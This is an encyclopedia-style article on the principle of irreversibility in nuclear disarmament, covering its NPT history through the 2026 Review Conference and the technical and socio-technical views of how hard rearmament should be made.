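# Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament and Its Verification

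## Where the principle came from and what it applies to

Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament is the principle that a state giving up some or all of its nuclear weapons should do so in a way that is hard to undo. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted it in 2000. Since 2010 they have listed it alongside verifiability, meaning that other states can check what a disarming state has done, and transparency, meaning that the state is open about what it has and does. Most people who work on the subject treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, based on how hard, slow, costly and detectable it would be to undo a given step. A state that gives up its bombs still knows how to build them, so with enough money and determination it could in principle always start again. The parties have never settled how hard reversal must be, or which parts of a weapons programme the principle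 covers.

### What there is to give up

Every nuclear weapon depends on fissile material that can sustain a nuclear explosion, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium below 20% is low-enriched, and most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It builds up in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Civil nuclear industries also use enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a state can shut every plant that served its weapons and still have others of the same kind.

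A warhead's pit is its shaped fissile core. High explosives around the pit compress it until a chain reaction starts, and in most modern warheads the resulting nuclear explosion ignites a second, more powerful stage. The delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries the warhead to its target.

A state can remove warheads from its missiles and later put them back. If it goes further and dismantles a warhead by separating the fissile parts from the high explosives, it still has a pit that it could reuse, because plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapon plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Disposition goes beyond dismantlement by changing the form of surplus fissile material, or disposing of it, so that it is hard to use in weapons again. Even then, the state would still have its nuclear weapons complex (the plants, laboratories, people and institutions that design,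 make and maintain the weapons) unless it closed or converted that as well.

### The treaty and its review conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty classes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All the other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states and have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons are outside the treaty's review process.

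In return for that promise, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Article VI, which commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026, *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*). Article VI has no timetable and no provisions for what should happen to the weapons, the material or the factories afterwards.

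The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their pledge under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its safeguards use accounting and inspections to check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only by voluntary offer.

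The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. Only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced one. Anything the parties have jointly accepted about irreversibility therefore dates from 2000 and 2010.

### From a working group to step 5

The principle began as a practical concern between the United States and Russia. After the Cold War, both were withdrawing and dismantling thousands of warheads, and each wanted some assurance that the other would not put them back. As Mayhew and Sokov recount in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, a short history from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the arms control treaties of the period dealt with delivery vehicles because missiles and bombers are much easier to count than warheads. The treaties set rules for destroying or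 converting these vehicles so that neither side could restore them quickly or in secret. No comparable rules covered the warheads or their fissile material.

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to set up a joint working group to fill that gap, and its subject became known as "safeguards, transparency and irreversibility". The two sides discussed exchanging data on their stocks of warheads and fissile material and letting each other check the material from dismantled warheads. This required a legal agreement on sharing secret information, which they never concluded, and the talks ended in 1995. Irreversibility here had the fairly narrow meaning that material removed from a weapon should not go back into one.

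From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to verify that fissile material from weapons was not used in weapons again. According to Mayhew and Sokov, the three parties devised a workable way to verify plutonium, but they had not resolved the question of irreversibility, a central goal, when new administrations in both countries lost interest.

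By then the word had entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process. At the 2000 Review Conference the parties agreed on 13 "practical steps" to implement Article VI. Step 5, as reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000), is a single line that extends irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and to "other related arms control and reduction measures". It does not specify who should apply the principle, which objects it covers, or how to tell whether it has been applied. But since the line includes "reduction measures", the principle applies to every cut made on the way to a world without nuclear weapons, as well as to that final state.

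Two neighbouring steps also concern irreversibility, though they don't use the word. In step 8 the parties called for completing the Trilateral Initiative, which lapsed two years later. In step 10 they asked all the nuclear-weapon states to put surplus fissile material under international verification to keep it permanently outside military programmes.

### The 2010 action plan

Ten years later the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, with four actions related to irreversibility. Norway and the United Kingdom set out the text of those four actions in *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021), a working paper they submitted to a later review conference.

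| Provision | Operative words | What the parties left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (2000) | The principle is "to apply to nuclear disarmament" and to arms control and reductions | Who applies it, to what, and how hard a step must be to undo |
| Action 2 (2010) | All parties "commit to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" when they implement their treaty obligations | What applying the principle consists of, above all for a state that has no nuclear weapons |
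| Action 16 (2010) | Encourages nuclear-weapon states to declare surplus fissile material to the IAEA, so that it "remains permanently outside military programmes" | How much is surplus, since each state decides that for itself |
| Action 17 (2010) | Encourages all states to support legally binding verification of the "irreversible removal of fissile material" that is surplus to military needs | Whether a legal promise makes removal irreversible, or only a physical change in the material |
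| Action 18 (2010) | Encourages states to begin "dismantling or conversion for peaceful uses" of plants that make fissile material for warheads | When the process must end, and whether a converted plant may convert back |

The strongest verb in the table, "commit", appears only in action 2, which is also the vaguest entry because the parties commit to a set of principles. The provisions on particular material and plants only encourage action. States also disagree about whether the 13 steps and the action plan bind them.

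Action 2 changed who the principle applies to. In 2000 irreversibility could be read as applying only to the nuclear-weapon states, since only they had anything to disarm. In 2010 every party committed to it. Action 17 was the first to apply the principle to something specific, fissile material, but only to material that a nuclear-weapon state has itself designated as surplus. The plants that produce it are mentioned only in action 18, which does not contain the word irreversible. None of the four actions deals with the factories that assemble warheads, or with the laboratories and the people who work in them.

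### What states did with the commitment

Norway and the United Kingdom wrote their paper in November 2021 because they saw "no common definition or unified understanding" of the principle. They reviewed states' national reports on carrying out the 2000 and 2010 commitments, looking for what each had done about irreversibility. Very few states, with or without nuclear weapons, had given any details.

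The five nuclear-weapon states rarely mentioned irreversibility in their 2015 reports. The United States mentioned it twice, once about a briefing that it and Russia had given the other three and once about North Korea. Russia mentioned it once, to declare itself ready for "verified and irreversible reduction". France mentioned it four times, twice about its dismantled test site in the Pacific, once about its closed fissile material plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, and once about North Korea. China and the United Kingdom did not mention it. In their 2019 reports, China used the term to urge the states with the largest arsenals to cut them, and the United Kingdom used it once in connection with verification research and once about North Korea.

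Of the ten mentions, four concern somebody else's disarmament, and only the three about French sites describe something the reporting state had itself dismantled. The French case is substantial, since France estimated that decommissioning the two plants would cost €6 billion, of which it had spent €2 billion by then.

But a state's failure to mention irreversibility in a report is weak evidence that it ignored the principle in practice. In 2015 the United States and Russia both gave detailed accounts of how they were disposing of uranium and plutonium from weapons, probably the most relevant thing either had done, and neither connected it with irreversibility. Norway and the United Kingdom offered several possible reasons for the general lack of reporting: states may find the principle unclear or hard to report on, may think a report unnecessary, or may have taken no steps worth mentioning.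 The reports alone are not enough to tell which of these reasons applies. Reports from non-nuclear-weapon states were no more informative. Canada listed the UN resolutions on the principle that it had co-sponsored, and Australia listed its support for a test ban, IAEA safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones. Both were using a template, drawn up by a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, that included support for resolutions as an example of applying irreversibility.

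### Two distinctions

The more lasting part of the paper is a pair of distinctions that later work has mostly kept. The first is between irreversible steps towards disarmament and irreversibility in a world that has already disarmed. Norway and the United Kingdom insist that the one need not lead to the other. A state could melt down every pit it owned and still keep the plants and staff to make new ones. A disarmed world might also prove stable for reasons that have little to do with how the warheads were dismantled, for instance because no government saw a use for them any more. The second distinction is between steps that should be irreversible and steps that need not be. The two governments would have states decide at which stages irreversibility is both practicable and desirable, and accept other standards elsewhere.

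The other distinction is between removing weapons and material that exist and restricting the capacity to make more. States have used the word irreversible for both, rather unevenly:

- On removal, the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest grouping of developing countries, holds that taking weapons off deployment or alert is no substitute for irreversible cuts. Several states treat the transfer of surplus fissile material to civil use under IAEA verification as the important step. Hardly any mention the dismantlement of warheads in this connection, or the methods of disposition.
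- On capacity, states have attached the word to an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, to the closing or conversion of the plants, and to the dismantling of test sites. This usage is widespread, although neither step 5 nor actions 2 and 17 mention production at all.

Dismantlement scarcely features, which is strange because most outsiders would consider it the central part of disarmament. One explanation is that the 2010 text draws attention to surplus material. Another is that a state can easily reverse dismantlement alone if it keeps the pit and the people who know how to build a weapon around it.

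Safeguards show why it matters what the principle of irreversibility applies to. In 2012 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that presses for disarmament, complained that a nuclear-weapon state could place surplus material under IAEA safeguards and later withdraw it for weapons. This was true of safeguards under a voluntary offer, so a state could comply fully with action 16 and then reverse what it had done. The coalition concluded that such safeguards gave no assurance of irreversible removal.

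Norway and the United Kingdom did not try to define the principle themselves. They wrote that complete irreversibility is "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve" because many states will keep scientific expertise even in a disarmed world. Far-reaching restrictions could also conflict with Article IV of the treaty, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Their stated goal was disarmament "as irreversible as practical", without specifying who decides what is practical.

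The United Kingdom, which co-wrote the paper, had raised the ceiling on its own warhead stockpile in March 2021, eight months before the paper, after years of reductions. This was a reversal under a strict reading of step 5, but it may not have been under a reading that considers only material and plants. The parties had not agreed on anything that settled which reading was right.

### The Wilton Park meetings and the 2022 draft

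The British and Norwegian governments also paid for meetings of officials and outside experts on irreversibility. Wilton Park, a conference centre that belongs to the British Foreign Office, held them each March from 2022 to 2025, in partnership with the two countries' foreign ministries.

The opening meeting took place three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had revived public argument about whether states are wise to disarm at all. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) records a participant's argument that irreversibility is not yet a legal principle in the sense that the International Court of Justice would recognise, because it lacks the clarity that a tribunal needs. The legal community, the same person added, generally regards it as a political commitment. Another participant proposed five degrees to which states could lock in reductions:

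1. dismantling warheads and removing their fissile material;
2. destroying all the pits;
3. a verifiable commitment to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes;
4. eliminating enrichment and reprocessing plants;
5. abandoning all nuclear infrastructure, including civil power.

The third rung fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a promise, while the other four are things a state does to objects. A government could break a promise overnight, but a demolished enrichment plant would stay demolished. Article IV makes the top rung the hardest to ask for. The list also shows how much two people can differ when both call for irreversible disarmament, since one may have in mind an empty warhead store and the other a country without nuclear power stations.

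That August the tenth Review Conference met in New York. Norway and the United Kingdom held a side event on irreversibility there, and the draft final document addressed the subject. According to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* (2024), the drafters acknowledged that it needed further work and called on the parties to build an understanding of how to apply irreversibility measures. This would have been a modest advance on 2010, since the parties would have agreed to work out what their earlier commitment meant. The conference did not adopt the document because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. No state is on record as having blocked the document over irreversibility.

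The March 2023 meeting led to a set of research papers on the technical side of the subject. That August, Norway spoke for four states at a preparatory session for the next review conference. The UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* names them as Austria, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom. The group was unusual because Austria and Mexico are leading supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws the weapons altogether, and the United Kingdom refuses to join it.

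At the third meeting, in March 2024, participants disagreed about whether irreversibility needed a definition at all. Some thought a single narrow definition would be confining and that arguing over one distracted from the work. They did converge on treating irreversibility as a spectrum. Wilton Park also reports a distinction between verifying that a step is irreversible and verifying that nobody is undoing it. An inspector could do the first once, by examining what remains of a demolished plant, but the second would have to continue indefinitely.

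The fourth meeting, in March 2025, was held to work out how to present irreversibility to the 2026 Review Conference and get it into the outcome, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025). Support was growing. Later that spring, 30 states backed Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, up from four for its 2023 predecessor.

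### The 2026 Review Conference

The eleventh Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward for adoption. The draft included the principle of irreversibility, but the document again failed over a different issue. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure chiefly to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, and Iran, whose safeguarded nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked, would not accept it.

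The history of the drafts suggests that an agreed text would have added little anyway. The president cut them from 13 pages to eight, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. According to the United Nations account, the passages removed or weakened included the one on dismantling or converting fissile material plants, which had been the substance of action 18. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an anonymous and unverified comparison of two earlier versions, reports that the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency moved from a numbered paragraph to the preamble between 13 and 17 May. Four days later the president cut the preamble from 19 clauses to seven, as Elbahtimy (2026) noted in *One Day To Go*, an analysis of that draft that does not list the deleted clauses.

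Accounts also differ on how the last drafts treated the older commitments, including step 5 and action 2. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says the unadopted text "reaffirms" them. Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) says that by 21 May the drafters only "recalled" them, a distinctly weaker term in diplomatic usage. "Recalled" is probably correct, because Rauf, a former IAEA official, compared the late drafts paragraph by paragraph.

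Outside the negotiated text, irreversibility received more support than ever before. Norway delivered a joint statement on the principle for 39 states, including one nuclear-weapon state, the United Kingdom. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, which host American nuclear weapons, all signed, as did Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s. The 39 states described irreversibility as a spectrum of legal, economic, social, political and technical measures that together make rebuilding "as difficult as possible". They said that nothing is ever truly irreversible and that the capacity to make nuclear weapons cannot go to zero, but that states can eliminate weapons irreversibly. Participants at Wilton Park had concluded the same thing in nearly the same words two years earlier. These seemingly contradictory claims are consistent if "irreversibly"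 refers to particular warheads, which can be gone for good while the ability to build others remains.

The signatories also said that efforts to understand irreversibility are not a precondition for starting to disarm, presumably to prevent a nuclear-weapon state from using the missing definition as a reason to wait. They wanted the discussion to concentrate on what the nuclear-weapon states do, although action 2 covers everybody.

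In New York, the Arms Control Association, a campaign group, charged in a statement to the conference that France's newly announced plan to enlarge its arsenal violated the principle of irreversibility. France also has the best record of any state on the restriction side, having dismantled its fissile material plants at great expense. A state that has done this can still build more warheads from material it already has. Whether France broke a commitment depends on whether step 5 covers the number of warheads, the means of making fissile material, or both, and the parties have never specified which.

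The 39 states had asked the conference to set aside time in the next review cycle to discuss irreversibility. The conference produced no document in which to record the request. Preparatory meetings start again in 2028, and the next Review Conference is due in 2031.

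## The view that irreversibility means time, cost and risk of detection

The most developed answer to the question the treaty parties left open is technical. It measures irreversibility by what a state would have to do, spend and risk to rearm. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) set out the standard version of this view. The Swiss foreign ministry commissioned the study from VERTIC, a London charity that works on treaty verification. The study deals mostly with materials and plants because a companion study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute covered politics, society and law.

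### From yes or no to a scale

Cliff and colleagues started with the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines something irreversible as something that "cannot be undone, repealed, or annulled". No disarmament step meets that standard, because knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons survives and more countries are coming to rely on civil nuclear industries. They thought the dictionary meaning had been unhelpful, leading some analysts to dismiss irreversible disarmament as impossible and others to keep using the word without defining it.

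They took their alternative from the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had argued that the useful question about environmental and health damage is what reversing it would cost. For nuclear disarmament, they defined irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal". This definition puts disarmament steps on a scale, from those a government could undo by a simple decision to those that would take a huge national effort to undo. A state with no warheads but with all its pits in storage is near the easily reversed end, and they suggested calling it unarmed instead of disarmed.

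The idea predates the study. In 1964, IAEA members were discussing when safeguards on a batch of nuclear material could end. They noted that recovering material might be technically possible but make no economic sense, and they wanted to consider cost as well as technology in deciding whether material was "practically irrecoverable" (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025, *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*).

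The best argument for the technical view is that it doesn't rely on anyone's intentions. Cliff and colleagues accept that political and social opposition to nuclear weapons may do much to keep a state disarmed. But a new leader or a new threat could end that opposition, and the main obstacles left would be the changes the state had already made to its material and plants. A scale also helps other governments plan. If they know roughly how long a neighbour would need to rebuild a given number of weapons, they have less reason to assume the worst. A scale also allows credit for partial steps, a point made in Wilton Park's background paper for the 2022 meeting, which added that different measures may suit different countries.

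### Five factors and five levels

Once a state has dismantled all its warheads, Cliff and colleagues hold that the difficulty of reversal depends above all on five things:

1. how much fissile material it still has in the form of intact pits;
2. how much it has in other forms;
3. its capacity to make more fissile material and to shape it into pits;
4. whether it has plants for assembling warheads;
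5. whether it has missiles or aircraft that could deliver them reliably.

These factors interact. A state with plenty of pits does not need a pit factory, and one with a large stock of plutonium can manage without a reprocessing plant, so closing either plant matters much more once those stocks are gone. Cliff and colleagues conclude that fissile material matters most, because without it the pit factory and the assembly plant have nothing to work on. They consider delivery vehicles secondary, since many can also carry conventional weapons, a state can often reverse a conversion quickly, and even a civil aircraft or ship might deliver a nuclear weapon.

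They therefore built their five levels around fissile material. Each level includes everything below it. To show what the levels involve, they invented three countries. The largest, Country A, is a Western nuclear-weapon state with 129 warheads. It has a civil and a military enrichment plant, a power reactor, and a second reactor and a reprocessing plant that make plutonium for weapons.

| Level | What the state adds | What this means in Country A | Where rearmament would have to start |
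|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles all warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons | 129 warheads taken apart; military plants shut or converted | Reassembling warheads around the old pits |
| 2 | Destroys the pits | Uranium from the pits diluted; plutonium burned in reactors or mixed into glass | Making new pits from the remaining stock |
| 3 | Destroys all highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and accepts monitoring of all nuclear facilities | No weapon-usable stock left; IAEA safeguards from the mine onwards | Making new material, in plants under inspection |
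| 4 | Eliminates enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Both enrichment plants and the reprocessing plant gone; reactor fuel from abroad | Building a new plant |
| 5 | Eliminates all nuclear facilities | Reactors and uranium processing gone too | Restarting the mine and rebuilding everything after it |

A participant at Wilton Park in 2022 proposed five degrees of irreversibility that closely follow this list, except that the third was only a promise of peaceful use. In the original list, level 3 also includes the destruction of every stock and inspectors at every plant, so it is a physical step like the others.

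Country A also shows how much reversibility can vary within a level. Before level 1 it takes its warheads off their missiles, which it could undo in hours or days. At level 1 it has to shut or convert its military plants, which it can do in several ways. If it maintains a closed plant, it can restart it quickly. If it stops maintenance, the plant decays, as a North Korean fuel factory did during an earlier freeze of that country's programme. If it fills the key rooms with concrete, building a new plant may be easier than recovering the old one. The civil enrichment plant keeps running at level 1. Its centrifuges could make weapon-grade uranium by running the same process for longer, and most of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium is suitable for reactor fuel.

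Level 2 takes time, so many of the 129 pits would still be intact if a crisis came halfway through. Cliff and colleagues suggest disabling these pits in the meantime by "pit-stuffing", a method promoted by the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn. Many modern pits are hollow, with a narrow tube leading inside. Technicians would push steel wire through the tube until a tangle of it filled the hollow. The explosives could then no longer compress the pit enough to set off a chain reaction. To use the pit again, the state would have to cut it open and remake it. Bunn thought a state could in principle disable thousands of warheads this way within weeks.

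Level 3 would put Country A in roughly the same position as a non-nuclear-weapon state that has its own enrichment plant today. Level 4 would go beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of any state, and Cliff and colleagues think states are very unlikely to accept it until they can rely on fuel from elsewhere. Cliff and colleagues also estimate that even at level 5, a country with Country A's industry and skills could probably rearm within a decade.

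The other two countries show that the same level can mean different things for different states. Country B is a developing state outside the treaty with 76 plutonium weapons and no enrichment plant. At level 4 it would have to rebuild its reprocessing plant or import precision equipment to enrich uranium, which makes it more dependent on outsiders than Country A. Country C is a treaty member that secretly built ten bombs. However much it dismantles, its neighbours will wonder whether it built an eleventh. This is a serious limit of the scheme. The levels describe what a state is known to have had, so a few hidden pits would put a state that had demolished all its plants back at level 1.

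The levels need not come in strict order either. A state that starts eliminating its stocks and plants only after dismantling its last warhead will still have most of them if it decides to rearm a year later. Cliff and colleagues therefore want states to start eliminating both while they are still reducing their arsenals.

### What inspection can and cannot do

Cliff and colleagues wanted to separate irreversibility from verifiability, which diplomats usually mention together. Inspection can reveal that a state is rearming, and the risk of being caught may deter the state if it expects a penalty. But inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to rearm. If a state keeps its pits in a store monitored by seals and cameras, its disarmament is well verified but still easy to reverse. A state that demolished its enrichment plants with no outsiders present would find that hard to reverse,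 but would also struggle to convince anyone it had done so. Cliff and colleagues think verification is most valuable to such a state. South Africa, for example, invited the IAEA in the early 1990s to confirm that it had destroyed its small arsenal.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states with and without nuclear weapons that also runs practical exercises, linked irreversibility more closely to verification. Its 2018 discussion paper, as Mayhew and colleagues summarise it, judged irreversibility by the cost, difficulty and time involved in rebuilding a nuclear capability, and by the likelihood that others would detect it. The first three criteria develop the VERTIC definition, and the fourth adds the chance of detection, which depends partly on the inspectors.

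Risk of detection is worth including because what a state demolishes affects how visible its rearmament would be. Cliff and colleagues themselves observe that an assembly plant would probably be easier to build, and less conspicuous, than a plant for making fissile material. Eliminating the fissile material plant therefore makes rearmament easier to detect as well as slower, even if the inspections stay the same.

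The Partnership also used the phrase "adequate irreversibility", which it thought required transparency and credible verification. According to Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, the test is whether a country could go back on its commitment without the observing country noticing. They object that this conflicts with the idea of a spectrum. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest, since a spectrum can have a threshold. The bigger problem is where the test would put that threshold. Taken literally, the sealed store of pits passes, because opening it would set off an alarm at once. If the state then had warheads within weeks, other governments would have known but been unable to do much about it.

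### Warning time

Detection is useful to the extent that it leaves time to act. Warning time is the rebuilding time minus the detection time, both counted from the decision to rearm. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose a disarmed state would need 24 months to produce ten warheads, and other states would notice after nine. They would have 15 months of warning, which is enough if they need 12 months to agree on a response and make it work. Further demolition that added six months to the rebuilding time would raise the warning to 21 months, and so would better inspection that caught the attempt six months sooner. Irreversibility and verification can therefore substitute for each other, although they are different things.

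Cliff and colleagues reason similarly about Country C at level 3, without giving numbers. They say its ability to rearm would depend heavily on enriching uranium faster than other states could mount an effective response, which they think is unlikely.

Where the 24 months come from also matters, because a state can do much of the work at the same time:

| Task (illustration) | Months | When it can start |
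|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the enrichment plant | 14 | At once |
| Enrich enough uranium | 5 | When the plant is ready |
| Rebuild the pit workshop | 9 | At once |
| Rebuild the assembly plant | 7 | At once |
| Make the pits and assemble ten warheads | 5 | When everything above is done |

The tasks add up to 40 months, but the state would finish in 24 because some tasks run in parallel. The rebuilding time depends only on the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, which engineers call the critical path. Here, the uranium takes 14 + 5 = 19 months, and the last task adds five. The pit workshop and the assembly plant are ready long before the uranium is.

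If the state had wrecked its pit workshop more thoroughly, so that rebuilding it took 15 months instead of nine, the total would still be 24 months, because the workshop would still be ready before the uranium. Adding the same six months to the rebuilding of the enrichment plant would bring the total to 30. Adding up the delays from each demolition would therefore overrate the extra damage to the workshop.

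But if the state has hidden enough highly enriched uranium for ten warheads, it can skip the first two tasks. The pit workshop is now on the longest chain, and the rebuilding time falls to 9 + 5 = 14 months. If detection still takes nine months, the warning time is only five. Even that is an overestimate, because inspectors would have no enrichment plant under construction to detect. In this case the extra damage to the pit workshop adds its full six months and brings the warning time to 11. A measure that adds no warning time when the state's declaration is complete can therefore protect against hidden material, which is a reason to dismantle more of the weapons complex than the longest chain alone would justify.

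A longer rebuilding time doesn't guarantee a longer warning time either. The same state might work slowly and in secret, taking 48 months and going undetected for the first 42. Other states would then have six months' warning, compared with 15 if it rushed. A government that feared interference would choose the slow route, so other states would need to plan for whichever route gave them the least warning. The Partnership's criteria can also conflict. Spending more on equipment and workers can speed up rebuilding, but a bigger effort is easier to detect, which makes it hard to combine cost, difficulty, time and detection into a single score.

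### How much is enough

The scale ranks disarmament steps but doesn't set the point at which a state may stop. Mayhew and colleagues list a shared understanding of what "sufficient" means among the things still to be worked out. The official formulas don't settle its meaning. Norway and the United Kingdom want states to combine measures until they reach "a sufficient level of irreversibility". Wilton Park's report on the 2024 meeting is a little more concrete. It proposes that disarmament should reduce a state's capabilities until rearming would take too much time and money to be politically viable. But political viability depends on how much a government wants the weapons.

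More technical study may not produce a threshold. The IAEA never formally defined "practically irrecoverable", probably on purpose, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Experts who met in 1989 to write criteria for waste containing small amounts of nuclear material could not agree on what "uneconomic to recover" meant in practice, or how to allow for how widely the amount of plutonium in waste varies between fuels. Two IAEA officials, Abdul Fattah and Nikolai Khlebnikov, proposed criteria in 1991 but conceded that universal ones would be unrealistic. Waste is also a far simpler matter than a whole weapons programme. The agency nevertheless carried the phrase over into its safeguards system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mayhew and colleagues take this as a sign that decisions about irreversible disposal will also need some flexibility.

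Elbahtimy, who co-wrote the VERTIC study, has since replied differently. Mayhew and colleagues report his argument that it is more useful to think about enhancing irreversibility than about achieving it in full. A state can then ask how much harder a measure would make rearmament, and whether that is worth the expense and intrusion, without first agreeing on an end point. This works well for a state deciding what to do next with a closed reactor or a store of pits. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to give up its last ten warheads, because that government needs to know whether its rivals' remaining capacity is low enough to live with, not only that it has fallen.

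Like the participants at Wilton Park in 2024, other specialists disagree over whether the principle needs a definition. Mayhew and colleagues cite Irma Arguello, who thinks irreversible disarmament is impossible without a clear, shared definition, and Alice Spilman, who thinks a single detailed vision is neither necessary nor possible. John Gower and Christine Parthemore reject the principle altogether, arguing that it limits progress to what the five nuclear-weapon states can agree on. Mayhew and colleagues expect any working definition to come out of negotiations on a particular agreement and to keep changing afterwards, as safeguards have since the 1950s.

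Using warning time, those negotiators could at least compare it with the time other states need to respond. Irreversibility would be sufficient if the warning time were longer. The answer would differ from country to country and depend on estimates that governments are bound to dispute, especially estimates of their own speed in responding. The test is still more demanding than the Partnership's, because the sealed store of pits would fail it.

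Neither test measures how much a government is willing to sacrifice for nuclear weapons. Cliff and colleagues put Libya towards the hard-to-reverse end of their scale because it had little industry and few specialists, and they expected a new weapons programme there to take a monumental effort. But they also point to North Korea, which built the bomb despite having few resources.

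## The view that institutions and skills must be unmade

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, gives more weight to a government's willingness to sacrifice for nuclear weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) distinguishes a disarmed state's capacity to rearm (its materials, plants and expertise) from its intent to do so. He accepts VERTIC's scale of cost and difficulty, but thinks work on irreversibility has concentrated on arms control, law and verification and neglected the people and organisations that keep an arsenal going. In his view, disarmament is irreversible to the extent that a state has taken apart its whole nuclear weapons complex, including the skills, institutions and shared belief that the weapons are worth having.

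### A complex that somebody has to keep going

Ritchie borrows his ideas from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Its researchers treat an electricity network, for example, as a large socio-technical system whose machines work only because engineers, firms, regulators and politicians keep cooperating. A nuclear weapons complex depends on the same kind of cooperation. Somebody has to fund it, train recruits, write manuals, refurbish warheads and persuade each new set of politicians that it is worth the money. If this work stops, the complex begins to deteriorate, even if nobody has decided to disarm.

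Ritchie assumes that a state will lose the ability to make weapons unless it keeps working to preserve that ability, whereas the technical view assumes that a state can rearm unless it has destroyed something it needs.

Ritchie divides the complex into four elements: materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. He takes the first three from the sociologist Elizabeth Shove and her colleagues and adds institutions. A state can break the links between these elements without destroying the elements themselves. If it closes a weapons laboratory but the staff take jobs at a civil reactor nearby, a later government could bring them back. Ritchie calls this weak decline, a term from Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies disappear. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed. The materials are gone and the people who knew how to use them have died or forgotten, so a later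 government would have little to reconnect.

Another borrowed term is "exnovation", which the energy policy researcher Martin David uses to mean the opposite of innovation. A society exnovates a technology when it deliberately removes the infrastructure and so stops using the technology, as some countries are doing with fossil fuels. Ritchie contrasts this with "decrementalism", a gradual running down that can happen without anyone ordering it. Either could take a weapons complex into strong decline.

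Strong decline matters mainly because of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Ritchie relies on Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who argued in 1995 that weapon designers depend heavily on such knowledge and that a new generation would have to relearn it through experience. Even a state that had kept all its blueprints would then be reinventing nuclear weapons more than restarting production. MacKenzie compares this to a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven. Its libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a practical sense people would have uninvented the car.

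### The American complex after the Cold War

No established nuclear-armed state has disarmed, so Ritchie looks for partial cases. His main example is the United States in the 1990s, where he finds that all four elements weakened at once.

| Element | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Meanings | The Soviet threat that had justified the arsenal disappeared, and officials turned to terrorism, civil wars and smaller hostile states |
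| Institutions | Senior officials lost interest; the Pentagon eliminated the post of principal adviser on nuclear weapons; officers had no dedicated nuclear career track |
| Competencies | The laboratories had trouble attracting and keeping senior staff, who had few chances to practise the full range of design and production skills |
| Materials | The closure of the Rocky Flats plant ended production of the W-88 missile warhead; the Y-12 plant stopped processing uranium parts in 1994 after breaches of safety controls |

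Some members of Congress suspected the Clinton administration of disarming by stealth. Ritchie thinks the decline of the US nuclear weapons complex was largely unplanned, which is why it interests him. The country still wanted a large arsenal, but the complex was deteriorating because the people in charge had other priorities.

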